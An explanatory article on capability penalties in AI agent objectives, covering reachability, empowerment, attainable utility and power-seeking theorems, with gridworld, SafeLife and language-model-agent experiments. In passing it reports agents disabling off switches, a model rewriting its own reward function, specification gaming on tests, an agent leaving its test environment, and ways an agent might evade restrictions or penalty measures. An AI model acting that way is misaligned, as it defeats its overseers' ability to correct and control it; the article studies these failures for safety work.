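# Measuring capability inside an AI agent's objective

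## What a capability penalty is and why anyone would want one

A capability penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that counts growth in the agent's own abilities against it. An agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Ordinarily it benefits from becoming better at its work. Under a capability penalty, it has to weigh the benefit of any gain in skill, knowledge, money or computing power against the penalty for that gain. The idea comes from research on impact penalties, which penalize an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. To write down a capability penalty, a designer must first choose a number to represent capability (the capability measure), and that choice is hard.

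### A safe with a three-digit code

Suppose an agent has one attempt to open a safe with a three-digit code. The safe holds a prize of 100. To the agent, all 1,000 codes are equally likely, so a guess opens the safe with probability 0.001.

The agent could improve on that. The owner may have left the code on a slip of paper in a drawer, and the agent could read it. It could buy more attempts. It could practise on other safes until it can interpret the clicks of the dial. If it already holds an encrypted note containing the code, it needs only computing time to decrypt it. Most people would agree that the agent becomes more capable each time, but it gains a fact in the first case, a resource in the second, a skill in the third and the result of a calculation in the fourth.

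Researchers usually describe such situations as Markov decision processes. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, here the true code, the attempts left and the money in hand. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and a reward is the number it receives for doing so, here 100 for opening the safe and 0 for anything else. A policy, written π, is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

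Two kinds of value follow from these. The policy value V^π(s) is the reward that the agent's actual policy would collect on average from state s onwards:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The optimal value V*(s) is the highest such figure that any policy could achieve from s.

The best policy in a state can depend on facts the agent doesn't know. In the safe example, the true code is part of the state, so if the code is 417, the best policy is to enter 417, and V* is 100. An agent that doesn't know the code can follow that policy only by luck. It has to act on its belief state, meaning its probabilities over the facts it cannot observe, which here are 0.001 for each code. The best policy from that belief state earns 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 on average. If the agent's actual policy is to walk past safes without touching them, its V^π is 0. All three values correctly describe the same agent in front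 of the same safe, so a designer has to decide which of them, if any, to call its capability.

### The general form and its four choices

An early version of the formula appears in the work of Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They gave an AI the utility function U = u − μR, where u is its task, R measures its impact on the world and μ sets how much the impact matters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, applied the same subtraction at every time step. The agent receives

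r(s, a) − β · d(new state; baseline state)

where r is the task reward, d is the deviation of the new state from a baseline, and β is a scaling factor. They were after side effects, such as broken vases. Put a capability measure inside d and the formula becomes a capability penalty, which leaves the designer with four things to settle.

The designer of a capability penalty has to choose which quantity to measure. Krakovna and colleagues wrote a family of deviation measures as weighted sums of differences in value, where the values might be how easily the agent can reach each state or how well it could serve each of a set of goals. The designer also has to choose a baseline, such as the starting state or the state that would have come about if the agent had done nothing.

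A capability penalty can apply to losses, gains or any change, and this choice tends to get too little care. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, penalizes only losses, which makes sense if the worry is that the agent will break things. But an agent that obtains a thousand attempts at the safe without closing off any options incurs no penalty. To restrain capability, the designer has to reverse the subtraction so that it penalizes gains, or penalize change in both directions and accept that this also penalizes the agent for becoming weaker.

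The scale β sets how heavily the penalty counts against the task. In Krakovna and colleagues' examples, the penalty should outweigh the few steps an agent saves by walking through a vase, but it should not stop the agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette. In the case of the safe, suppose some action would raise the expected prize from 0.1 to 100. Discounting aside, an agent that maximizes the formula takes the action if β · d is less than 99.9 and doesn't if β · d is more. A large enough prize can therefore outweigh the penalty on any amount of capability, which is why Armstrong and Levinstein wanted the task term u to have an upper bound and the penalty to have none. In 2018 Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, suggested that designers calibrate the scale against a tiny reference action, such as making a single paperclip, and allow the agent a fixed budget of such units.

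### Why agents would seek capability

An AI system may be able to alter its own software or hardware. Omohundro (2008) argued that the system will be highly motivated to find good changes, because they last and so benefit it over its entire future. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made this part of a broader claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list of such aims includes cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. An agent does better with the code whether it wants the 100 for paperclips or for a hospital.

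Mathematical results support a version of this. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Turner and colleagues, relies on a symmetry. Suppose going left leads to one final state and going right leads to a choice of two. For every assignment of rewards that makes left better, some reshuffling of the same rewards makes right better, and two of the three states where the highest reward could fall are on the right. If the three rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the highest is on the right two times out of three. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the argument beyond perfect optimizers, for instance to any decision procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes.

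Philosophers have since objected. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, draws an agent's desires at random and asks which choices they make rational. He finds a tendency to leave less to chance, to preserve one's own desires and to keep more choices open for later, but no tendency to pursue cognitive enhancement or resources as such. He argues that people wrongly infer that something is rational to pursue because it would be useful to have. A billion dollars would help him with his aims, but he does not try to become a billionaire because it would take too much of his time. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes the same distinction and adds that agents have several goals at once. He could use the money from a bank robbery, for example, but he also values the rule of law.

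Bostrom had allowed for some of this. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own, and it may prefer to do without knowledge that takes a lot of resources. His example is the sea squirt larva, which fixes itself to a rock and then digests part of its brain. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He counts resources, information and cognitive enhancement as forms of power and concludes that there is some truth in the claim of convergence. But one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals, which limits the claim's use for prediction. It is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

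The dispute matters less for capability penalties than for forecasts of catastrophe, because a designer usually knows the task and can ask whether capability is useful for it and easy to get. A slip of paper in an unlocked drawer is both. Gallow's emphasis on the downsides of acquiring capability also helps to explain how a penalty could work, since a penalty adds a downside where the environment has none.

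One reason a designer might mind an agent becoming more capable is trust. Grace's *When will AI surpass us at being limited?* (2026) points out that people may prefer a human accountant to an extremely capable AI system if they can be sure that the human can't hack their accounts but can't be sure about the AI. The more common reason in the safety literature is speed. Arbital's *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement* lists rapid capability gains, and large gains between training and testing, among the main reasons to expect trouble in aligning a general AI system. Even if people have checked the weaker system, nobody has checked the stronger one it turns into.

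### Brakes and incentives

A designer could restrict the agent directly, for example by capping its hardware or denying it access to its own code, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, the alignment theorist who wrote much of the wiki Arbital, considers this a poor sole defence. Restrictions leave the agent's incentives unchanged, so a capable agent will search for ways around them. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* argues that relying on this search to fail is unwise, because people can only rule out the routes they have thought of. An agent without an internet connection might produce radio signals by modulating its memory accesses, or persuade an operator to connect it, and there may be other routes that nobody has imagined. If a restriction is in the agent's own code, an agent that rewrites itself and is indifferent to the restriction would tend to leave it out of the next version, as Arbital's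 *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* observes.

Yudkowsky concludes that designers should remove the incentive and keep the brake as a fallback, just as nuclear plant operators work to prevent meltdowns even though the plant has a containment shell.

A capability penalty is meant to remove an agent's incentive to gain capability, but on this argument it does so only partly. The task reward still makes capability attractive, and the penalty offsets this only for the forms of capability that the measure counts, so an optimizing agent has a reason to look for others. Arbital's experience with a similar problem is discouraging. An agent with a special clause that makes it want a shutdown button to exist still wants nobody to press the button. If designers patch that, the agent wants people not to want to press it. Arbital calls implementing its principle a major open problem.

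The opposite objection is that an agent with no incentive to gain capability would be useless. In the safe example, the agent's chance of success stays at one in a thousand unless it gains a fact, a resource, a skill or a decrypted note. Half of Armstrong and Levinstein's subject is how an AI that must barely affect the world can still do anything worth having. TurnTrout proved in a small theorem that if an action changes how well the agent could do at its own goal, it also changes how well the agent could do at one or more other goals. A penalty that covers every goal therefore always penalizes progress to some degree.

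In Turner's example, narrowly improving an algorithm for the job at hand changes an agent's ability to achieve most goals far less than inventing a powerful general-purpose algorithm does. A designer can hope for a measure that penalizes the narrow improvement lightly and the general one heavily. Most of the argument over particular measures is about whether they achieve this.

### Planners and trained networks

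So far we have assumed an agent that maximizes the formula. Some programs, such as planners, do this. A planner contains an explicit objective and a model of the world, and it searches for the course of action that scores highest. A penalty in the objective counts in every comparison the planner makes. Turner's 2018 proposal was for an agent of this kind.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, and reward affects them differently. During training, an algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network's weights, which makes some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less. The network does not have to contain the reward function or aim to maximize it. Turner now says in a notice at the top of his 2018 post that treating reward functions as "specifying goals" is a misconception. He argued in a 2022 essay that rewarding a robot for putting rubbish in a bin strengthens whatever computations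 led it to do so, and that those are mostly about rubbish rather than reward. He limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which are training algorithms that adjust behaviour directly without planning through a model of the world. He granted that the argument does not apply to AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by definition. Thorstad similarly distinguishes the function that training rewards from any function the trained system optimizes internally.

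According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern disputed this, arguing to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. In a later update, Turner stands by his claim that reward does not by definition become a system's goal, but he rates reward-seeking as more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. To support his claim, he cites an Anthropic experiment that nudged Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, which by his count it did in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is only one experiment, and he concedes that it tests only tampering. A model could choose its actions for the sake of reward without tampering with how that reward is assigned.

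The distinction determines how far the theory of capability penalties applies. The definitions hold whatever goes on inside the agent, because the number of states it could reach and the value of a piece of information to an ideal chooser are mathematical facts. Predictions about motive do depend on what goes on inside. A planner will leave the slip unread because reading it incurs a penalty of β · d, but a network trained under the same penalty may have learned to leave slips in drawers alone and may still read one lying on the desk. The same caution applies to predictions that an agent will look for gains the measure misses, or will bias its estimates of its own progress to reduce the penalty.

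Experiments have been done on both sides of this distinction. Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties on a tabular Q-learning agent in small grid worlds. This kind of agent keeps a table of estimated values and, given enough exploration, settles on the policy that maximizes the penalized reward, so for this purpose it behaves much like a planner. These results show what a formula rewards but give much less evidence about what a large language model would learn from it.

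A network can still learn to evade a capability penalty without intending to, because training favours any behaviour that lowers the measured capability, whether or not the actual capability falls. Turner distinguishes reward-seeking from specification gaming, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. He reports that current language models often do this.

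## Counting the states an agent can reach

Perhaps the most literal way to measure what an agent can do is to count the situations it could bring about. An agent that can leave the safe either open or shut has more options than one that can only leave it shut. Krakovna and colleagues start from a number for how easily an agent in state x can get to state y, which they call the reachability of y from x:

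R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ_r^N]

N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor. If the best policy is certain to arrive in three steps and γ_r is 0.99, R is 0.99³, or about 0.97. If no policy ever arrives, R is 0. With γ_r set to 1, speed stops mattering and R is the highest probability of ever arriving. A computer can work R out backwards from y. R(y; y) is 1, and for any other x

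R(x; y) = γ_r · max over a of Σ_z p(z | x, a) · R(z; y)

where p(z | x, a) is the probability that action a leads from x to z.

Krakovna and colleagues derive two deviation measures from this. Unreachability is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state:

d_UR = 1 − R(current; baseline)

Relative reachability takes every state s in turn and averages how much harder it has become to reach:

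d_RR = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states. The "max" discards every state that has become easier to reach. Swapping the two terms gives the reversed version that a capability penalty needs:

d_gain = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(current; s) − R(baseline; s), 0)

Taking the absolute difference instead gives the sum of the loss and the gain. Krakovna and colleagues tested losses alone and absolute differences, but not gains alone.

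Suppose we count three outcomes for the safe: open, shut with the attempt used, and shut with the attempt unused. An agent with no way of learning the code can reach these with probabilities 0.001, 0.999 and 1. An agent with the code can reach each with probability 1, since it can also enter a wrong code on purpose. The average gain from having the code is (0.999 + 0.001 + 0)/3, or one third. This works only if we calculate reachability from the agent's belief state. If the best policy may depend on the true code, as it does in V*, every probability is already 1 before the agent learns the code, so the measured gain is zero.

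If the slip of paper is back in its unlocked drawer, the agent without the code can read it and then open the safe. With γ_r = 1, the open safe was therefore already fully reachable, and reading the slip gains nothing. With γ_r = 0.99, reading it raises the reachability of the open safe from 0.9801 (two steps away) to 0.99 (one step away). This is a general weakness of the reversed measure. In a deterministic environment, an agent could already reach from its starting state anything it can reach from its present state, by passing through the present state. Without discounting, a penalty on gains relative to the starting state is therefore always zero. The penalty has more effect if the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, because an agent can lose options while doing nothing.

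### The box and the off switch

The gridworlds in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments are small simulated floors where an agent moves one square at a time. In the Box gridworld, a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still push it back. The agent receives 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per move, so without a further penalty it takes the short route. The researchers scored the long route as 1 and the short one as 0.

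Relative reachability scored close to 1 under all three baselines tested, and unreachability scored 0 under all three. An agent that pushes the box to the right can push it back, but it ends up on the other side of the box, so the original arrangement is not restored. Unreachability is therefore at its maximum of 1 whichever way the agent pushes the box, and because the penalty is the same on both routes, the agent takes the shorter one. The relative reachability penalty is higher for pushing the box into the corner, because the agent can then no longer reach any state in which the box is elsewhere.

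For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of the scale β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that gave the best behaviour by a standard the agent never saw. Unreachability failed at every value. That failure is stronger evidence than relative reachability's success, which had the benefit of tuning against a standard that a designer working in a new environment would not have.

Another gridworld is more relevant to penalizing capability. In it, an off switch will end the episode before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables the switch first. When the baseline was the starting state, every penalty kept the agent from disabling the switch. The researchers suggest this is probably because disabling it is irreversible. When the baseline was inaction, the agent disabled the switch under the versions of relative reachability that penalize only decreases, but not under those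 that penalize all differences. The same was true of attainable utility, a related measure that uses goals instead of states.

This follows from the formulas. If the agent had done nothing, the switch would have ended the episode and the agent could have reached no further states. Compared with that outcome, an agent that is still running can reach many more states and has lost access to almost none. A measure that counts only losses therefore leaves out the gain.

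The pattern did not hold in another gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode, so the pattern depends on how the programmer represents being switched off. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that penalizing all differences can hinder changes that people want the agent to make. A penalty on gains alone would share this problem, since opening the safe for its owner may also let the agent reach new states.

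### Empowerment

Relative reachability compares states one at a time. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, reduces an agent's options to a single number of bits. It treats the world as a communication line. The agent puts an action in at one end and an observation comes out at the other, and empowerment is the capacity of the line, meaning the largest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry into its future observations:

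E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) · p(s′ | a) · log₂[p(s′ | a) / p(s′)]

A is the action (or sequence of actions), S′ is the later observation, and p(a) is the probability that the agent picks each action. The mutual information I is how much, on average, someone who sees the outcome learns about the action. If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes, so two outcomes give 1 bit and eight give 3.

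Suppose the agent at the safe has one action. It can enter a code or leave the safe alone, and it then observes whether the safe is open. Its beliefs matter here as well as the physical situation, and *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) accordingly defines empowerment for a state together with a belief. Without the code, the safe stays shut if the agent leaves it alone and nearly always stays shut if it tries, so the outcome carries almost no information about what the agent did. The maximum occurs when it tries about 37% of the time, and comes to

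log₂(1 + 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹⁹) ≈ 0.0005 bits

An agent that knows the code can choose whether the safe ends up open or shut, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Without the code, its empowerment is above 0 only because it can choose not to try. If it had to enter a code, every choice would have the same one-in-a-thousand chance of opening the safe, and its empowerment would be exactly 0.

The maximum over p(a) matters too. An agent that knows the code still has 1,001 possible actions, and only one of them opens the safe. If it chose each action with equal probability, the mutual information would be about 0.011 bits, which badly understates its control. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) makes the same point with an example of 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect.

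Krakovna and colleagues considered a penalty on lost empowerment and found that it can miss some losses. If an agent can no longer reach one state but can now reach another, the number of reachable states is the same, so empowerment can be the same too. In their example, an agent replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase and incurs no penalty for destroying the vase. The problem is at least as serious for a capability penalty. An agent that gives up the ability to open this safe and acquires the ability to open a bank vault still has 1 bit. The reversed reachability measure would count the vault as a gain, because it compares state by state, but it would give the vault no more weight than any other state. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback.

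The designer also has to choose how many steps ahead to look. Turner (2022) objects in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that this choice is arbitrary, and gives an example in which empowerment keeps switching between values as the number of steps goes from odd to even. He also describes two small worlds that have equal empowerment, even though the agent can choose an intermediate state and a final state independently in only one of them. A measure based only on the final state doesn't capture this difference.

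Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use a version of empowerment that covers the whole sequence of states and lets the agent respond to what it sees on the way. Under the original definition, the agent must fix its actions in advance. In the example of the slip in the drawer, an agent that has to fix both steps beforehand can't use what it reads, so its control over the safe stays close to zero until it has the code. An agent that can respond is already able to choose between an open and a shut safe, because one of its plans is to read the slip and enter the code, so reading the slip doesn't increase its control.

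### How finely to describe a state

So far the agent has observed only whether the safe is open. A designer could also record whether the attempt has been used, or which code is on the dial. The physical situation is the same in every row below. "Reachability gain" is the reversed measure with γ_r = 1, calculated for an agent that could not otherwise have found the code.

| What the description records | Empowerment without the code | Empowerment with the code | Reachability gain |
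|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the safe is open | 0.0005 bits | 1 bit | 0.50 |
| Also whether the attempt has gone | 1 bit | 1.585 bits | 0.33 |
| Also which code is on the dial | 9.97 bits | 9.97 bits | 0.001 |

In the last row, the agent can leave the dial on any of 1,000 numbers or not touch it, whether or not it knows which number opens the safe. That gives log₂ 1,001 bits, and learning the code adds nothing. A designer who wrote the more detailed description hoping for a more accurate measure would end up with a penalty that omits the only gain worth worrying about.

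Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a result of this kind while studying how an AI assistant might measure the power of the human it serves. In their example, one interface gives the person seven switches that have no bearing on any goal. At each of three steps the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8³ possible histories, or 9 bits. The other interface freezes the switches but lets the person achieve one of four goals at any of the three steps, or none of them, which makes 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. Empowerment is far higher with the useless switches, and adding switches or steps can make the gap arbitrarily large. An objective that penalized capability measured this way would penalize an agent more for gaining control of seven irrelevant switches than for becoming able to achieve four things it might want.

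When quantities vary continuously, the designer must decide how much detail to count, because an agent with perfect control over a position could aim for infinitely many points. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) handles this by choosing which parts of the state a sensor picks up and adding noise to the readings, which keeps the capacity finite. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals instead of states, where a goal is any set of states that amounts to an event someone might want. They considered making each single state a goal but rejected the idea, partly because such goals behave badly when the model of the world becomes more detailed. Using sets of states helps, but someone then has to decide which sets to include, and counting states was appealing because it didn't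 require anyone to decide what mattered.

Even with a settled description, exact computation soon becomes impractical. Relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states. A world with ten independent yes-or-no facts has 1,024 states and about a million pairs, and with thirty facts it has around 10¹⁸ pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact measure is not tractable beyond gridworlds, and suggest sampling representative states. For empowerment, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which adjusts the action probabilities repeatedly until it finds the maximum. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes this as too much computation for a robot to do while operating. Looking further ahead requires even more, since ten possible actions at each of ten steps make ten billion sequences.

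### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

Nobody can list all the states that an agent can reach when it browses websites and calls software tools. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimate empowerment from records of what such agents did. They measure effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between the agent's present action and a randomly chosen later state, averaged over the states it visits. They use actions from the agent's actual policy instead of maximizing over p(a), so effective empowerment relates to channel capacity roughly as policy value V^π relates to optimal value V*.

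The EELMA method first converts each written observation and action into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then trains neural networks to pick out the observation that actually came later in a run from a set that includes observations from other runs. The networks score how well the later observation matches the present observation alone, and how well it matches the present observation and the action together. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much the action contributed.

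Song and colleagues checked this on a gridworld and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between rods, where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly. The estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values. They then varied the wording of the observations, so that the same position might appear as "agent is located at x=2,y=1" or in another phrasing. Direct counting treats each wording as a separate state, and its typical error was 0.302 bits in the gridworld and 0.438 bits in the puzzle, compared with 0.048 and 0.127 for EELMA. EELMA therefore deals with one form of the description problem, where several descriptions mean the same thing, but not with real differences that nobody cares about.

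The estimates also moved with changes to the agents that would be expected to affect capability. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the researchers compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all well behind the best models of 2026. Effective empowerment correlated with reward at 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four sites, though with only four models per site. Pooled across sites, the correlation was only 0.39, but that was still higher than the −0.04 to 0.16 for measures of how varied the agents' states and actions were.

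The exceptions show what the measure picks up besides capability. On the shopping site, empowerment had no clear relationship with reward, possibly because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than getting to the right page. Qwen did poorly on the simulated Reddit but had fairly high empowerment because it went to real websites outside the test in 40% of its runs. In a customer-service test where all the models nearly always failed, smaller models had higher empowerment than larger ones because they made up many different invalid tool calls and received many different error messages, which counted as influence over the future. The Qwen result may still be useful for safety monitoring, since an agent that leaves its test environment has reached states its designers didn't intend.

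The experiment closest to the safe involved a login page. The agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page of a shop's administration site and type them in, and GPT-4o with a one-step memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, against −0.094 for invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative value is an estimation error.) Most of the evidence comes from the password, as the difference for usernames alone was not statistically significant. Nobody had programmed the estimator to treat logging in as important, so the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to detect gains in access without listing them beforehand.

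Effective empowerment, which Song and colleagues used to evaluate agents, would be much easier to defeat if it were used as a penalty. Actions carry information only if they vary. The tests gave the agents many different goals, so their actions varied. But an agent with one goal that always takes the same action in the same state has an effective empowerment of zero, however capable it is. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their version, showing that an agent that pursues a fixed goal without any randomness generates no information through its actions. An agent that always reads the slip and then always enters the right code would receive no penalty.

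## Attainable utility: how well the agent could serve many goals

A count of reachable states gives an open bank vault no more weight than a moved chair. A designer who wants the vault to matter more can measure how well the agent could do at various goals if it tried. Attainable utility is the optimal value for some goal, whether or not the agent has that goal. Auxiliary goals are goals the designer picks only for this measurement. An agent that could do well at most of a long, varied list of them is capable in something close to the everyday sense.

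Turner built an impact penalty on this idea in 2018 and called the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The penalty for an action a is

Penalty(a) = Σ_u w(u) · |Q_u(a) − Q_u(∅)|

Here Q_u(a) is how well the agent could do at goal u after taking action a, ∅ is doing nothing, and w(u) is that goal's weight. Scores on each goal range from 0 to 1, and a deactivated agent scores 0 on all of them. Only future prospects count, and Turner compares this to the distinction between the dollars someone already has and the further dollars they could get within a year by acting optimally.

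The ideal version sums over every goal that a computer program could express, with less weight on goals that take longer to describe. Nobody can compute that sum, so the experiments have used between one and a few dozen auxiliary goals.

Turner wanted to protect people from badly specified objectives. If an agent stays able to serve many goals, it probably stays able to serve the one its designers should have given it, so the formula penalizes losses in attainable utility. It uses the absolute value of the change to penalize gains too, because an agent can gain attainable utility by avoiding shutdown. In one of Turner's examples, an agent thinks a human is 95% likely to switch it off. Each of its three auxiliary goals scores 1 for being in a particular square. If the agent disables the switch, its attainable utility for all three goals rises from 0 to 1 in 95% of cases, so the average change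 is 0.95. Turner divides this by 0.5, the impact of a small reference action, to get a penalty of 1.9. The agent leaves the switch alone because its own goal can never be worth more than 1, which is less than the penalty.

### No free attainable utility

Turner proved that an action that changes an agent's prospects for its own goal must also change its prospects for at least one other goal. Suppose an action improves the agent's prospects for its own goal. Goals assign scores to sequences of actions and observations, and the agent can choose its later actions freely whether or not it takes this one. The improvement must therefore come from a better chance of observing something that its goal scores highly. Any other goal that scores the same observation highly also becomes easier to achieve, and there is always at least one such goal. The argument for losses is similar.

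This theorem guarantees less than it seems to. A goal that assigns half as much utility to the same outcomes counts as a different goal, so the theorem would hold even if the action helped with nothing else. The theorem also covers all computable goals, and a designer's short list may leave out every goal whose attainable utility changes. For the penalty to restrain capability, useful gains have to show up across many goals, and only experiments can establish whether they do.

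### The safe with two auxiliary goals

Suppose the slip with the code is about to go through a shredder, so this is the agent's last chance to read it. One auxiliary goal scores 1 if the safe ends up open, and the other scores 1 if it ends up closed.

| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility after doing nothing | 0.001 | 1 |
| Attainable utility after reading the code | 1 | 1 |
| Change | 0.999 | 0 |

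The average change is 0.4995. Reading the code adds 99.9 to the expected prize, so a designer who wants the agent to leave the slip alone has to multiply the penalty by more than 99.9/0.4995, which is 200.

As with reachability, these figures hold only if the calculation starts from the agent's beliefs. They also depend on the list of goals. If the designer adds 98 goals unrelated to the safe, the average change falls to about 0.01. Counting states had a similar weakness, since irrelevant detail in the description could outweigh the gain that mattered.

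### Five small worlds

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tested the penalty in gridworlds. Their agents maximized

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

R is the task reward, and λ is a scale, like β in earlier formulas. Dividing by the total attainable utility makes the result the same whether the auxiliary goals are scored out of 1 or out of 100.

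The agent earned 1 for completing its task, and the researchers deducted 2 if it caused a particular side effect, though the agent could not observe this deduction. In the Options level, the agent should not push a crate into a corner. In Damage, it should not bump into a person pacing back and forth. In Correction, it should not disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it within two steps. In Offset, it should rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back. In Interference, it should not block a moving pallet.

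By default, there were 30 auxiliary goals. Each gave every state a random score between 0 and 1, so the goals contained no information about what the designers wanted.

| Version | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP looking one step ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP penalizing only decreases | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
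| AUP compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Correction is the most relevant level for a capability penalty because it is the only one where the unwanted incentive is to gain something. The version that penalized only decreases disabled the off-switch, which matches Krakovna and colleagues' finding for relative reachability.

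The one-step version failed for a less obvious reason. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the best policy for that goal would disable the switch one step later. The measured change is only 1, although disabling the switch lets the agent run indefinitely instead of being stopped. Full AUP avoids this by comparing "act, then wait" with "wait throughout" over nine steps, by which time the switch has ended the episode if the agent only waited.

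That fix works only when the opportunity has a deadline. If the slip is in an unlocked drawer instead of on its way to the shredder, it will still be there after nine steps of waiting, so reading it now incurs almost no penalty.

The most surprising finding was that just five random auxiliary goals were enough to discourage side effects. If attainable utilities for different goals changed independently, the researchers would have expected to draw an enormous number of goals before finding one that happened to have this effect. Turner and colleagues took the result as evidence that attainable utilities change together, so that wedging a crate in a corner makes most goals harder at once.

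Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five levels too if it used the same baseline and penalized absolute changes, so the table doesn't show that measuring goals works better than measuring states. They could more confidently claim that AUP takes less computation, since it needs only one value function for each auxiliary goal.

When λ was above 1, the agent never finished the level. Finishing reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty for finishing was exactly λ and the net reward was 1 − λ.

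### SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved from the gridworlds, which had dozens of states, to SafeLife, a set of games with billions. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Green patterns don't affect its reward, and the side-effect score measures how far they end up from where they would have been without the agent.

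Random scores for individual states would be too hard to learn here, so the researchers had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number. That number served as the only auxiliary reward, though nobody had chosen what it should mean. They then trained a second network for a million steps to learn the attainable utility for that reward. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on the penalized reward while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

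The baseline was PPO, a standard training algorithm, run on the unpenalized reward. In the task with randomly spawning cells, AUP earned 111% of PPO's reward with 39% of its side effects. In the easiest building task, AUP had 27.8% of PPO's side effects and earned slightly more reward. It did less well with more green cells on the board, where side effects fell only to 63% of PPO's and reward also fell, and in the task of removing red cells, where it eliminated only a quarter of the side effects.

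A cruder penalty on any change to the board prevented more damage than AUP in two of the tasks, but the agent given that penalty earned less reward. It usually earned none in the task with spawning cells.

Most of these agents played levels they had trained on. When every episode took place in a new level, the best AUP setting reduced side effects by about 22% with almost no loss of reward.

A further test varied the number of auxiliary goals, and the results are hard to square with the gridworlds.

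| Auxiliary goals | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| none (PPO) | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| 4 | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 1.27 | 0.2 |

In the gridworlds, extra goals had reduced side effects without hurting the task. Here, an agent with eight goals achieved practically nothing, and one with four gave up most of the reward for little benefit. Turner and colleagues could not explain this. They suspected that a single goal works well because destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, but that doesn't explain why more goals would work worse.

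The SafeLife results are good evidence that the penalty can train a neural network to avoid side effects. They are much weaker evidence that it limits capability, because the score measures damage to green cells. An agent that became far more powerful without damaging them would have scored perfectly.

### Power as an average over goals

In later work, Turner defined an agent's power, written POWER, as its average optimal value over a whole distribution of goals. Leaving out some rescaling,

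POWER(s) = E_R[V*_R(s)]

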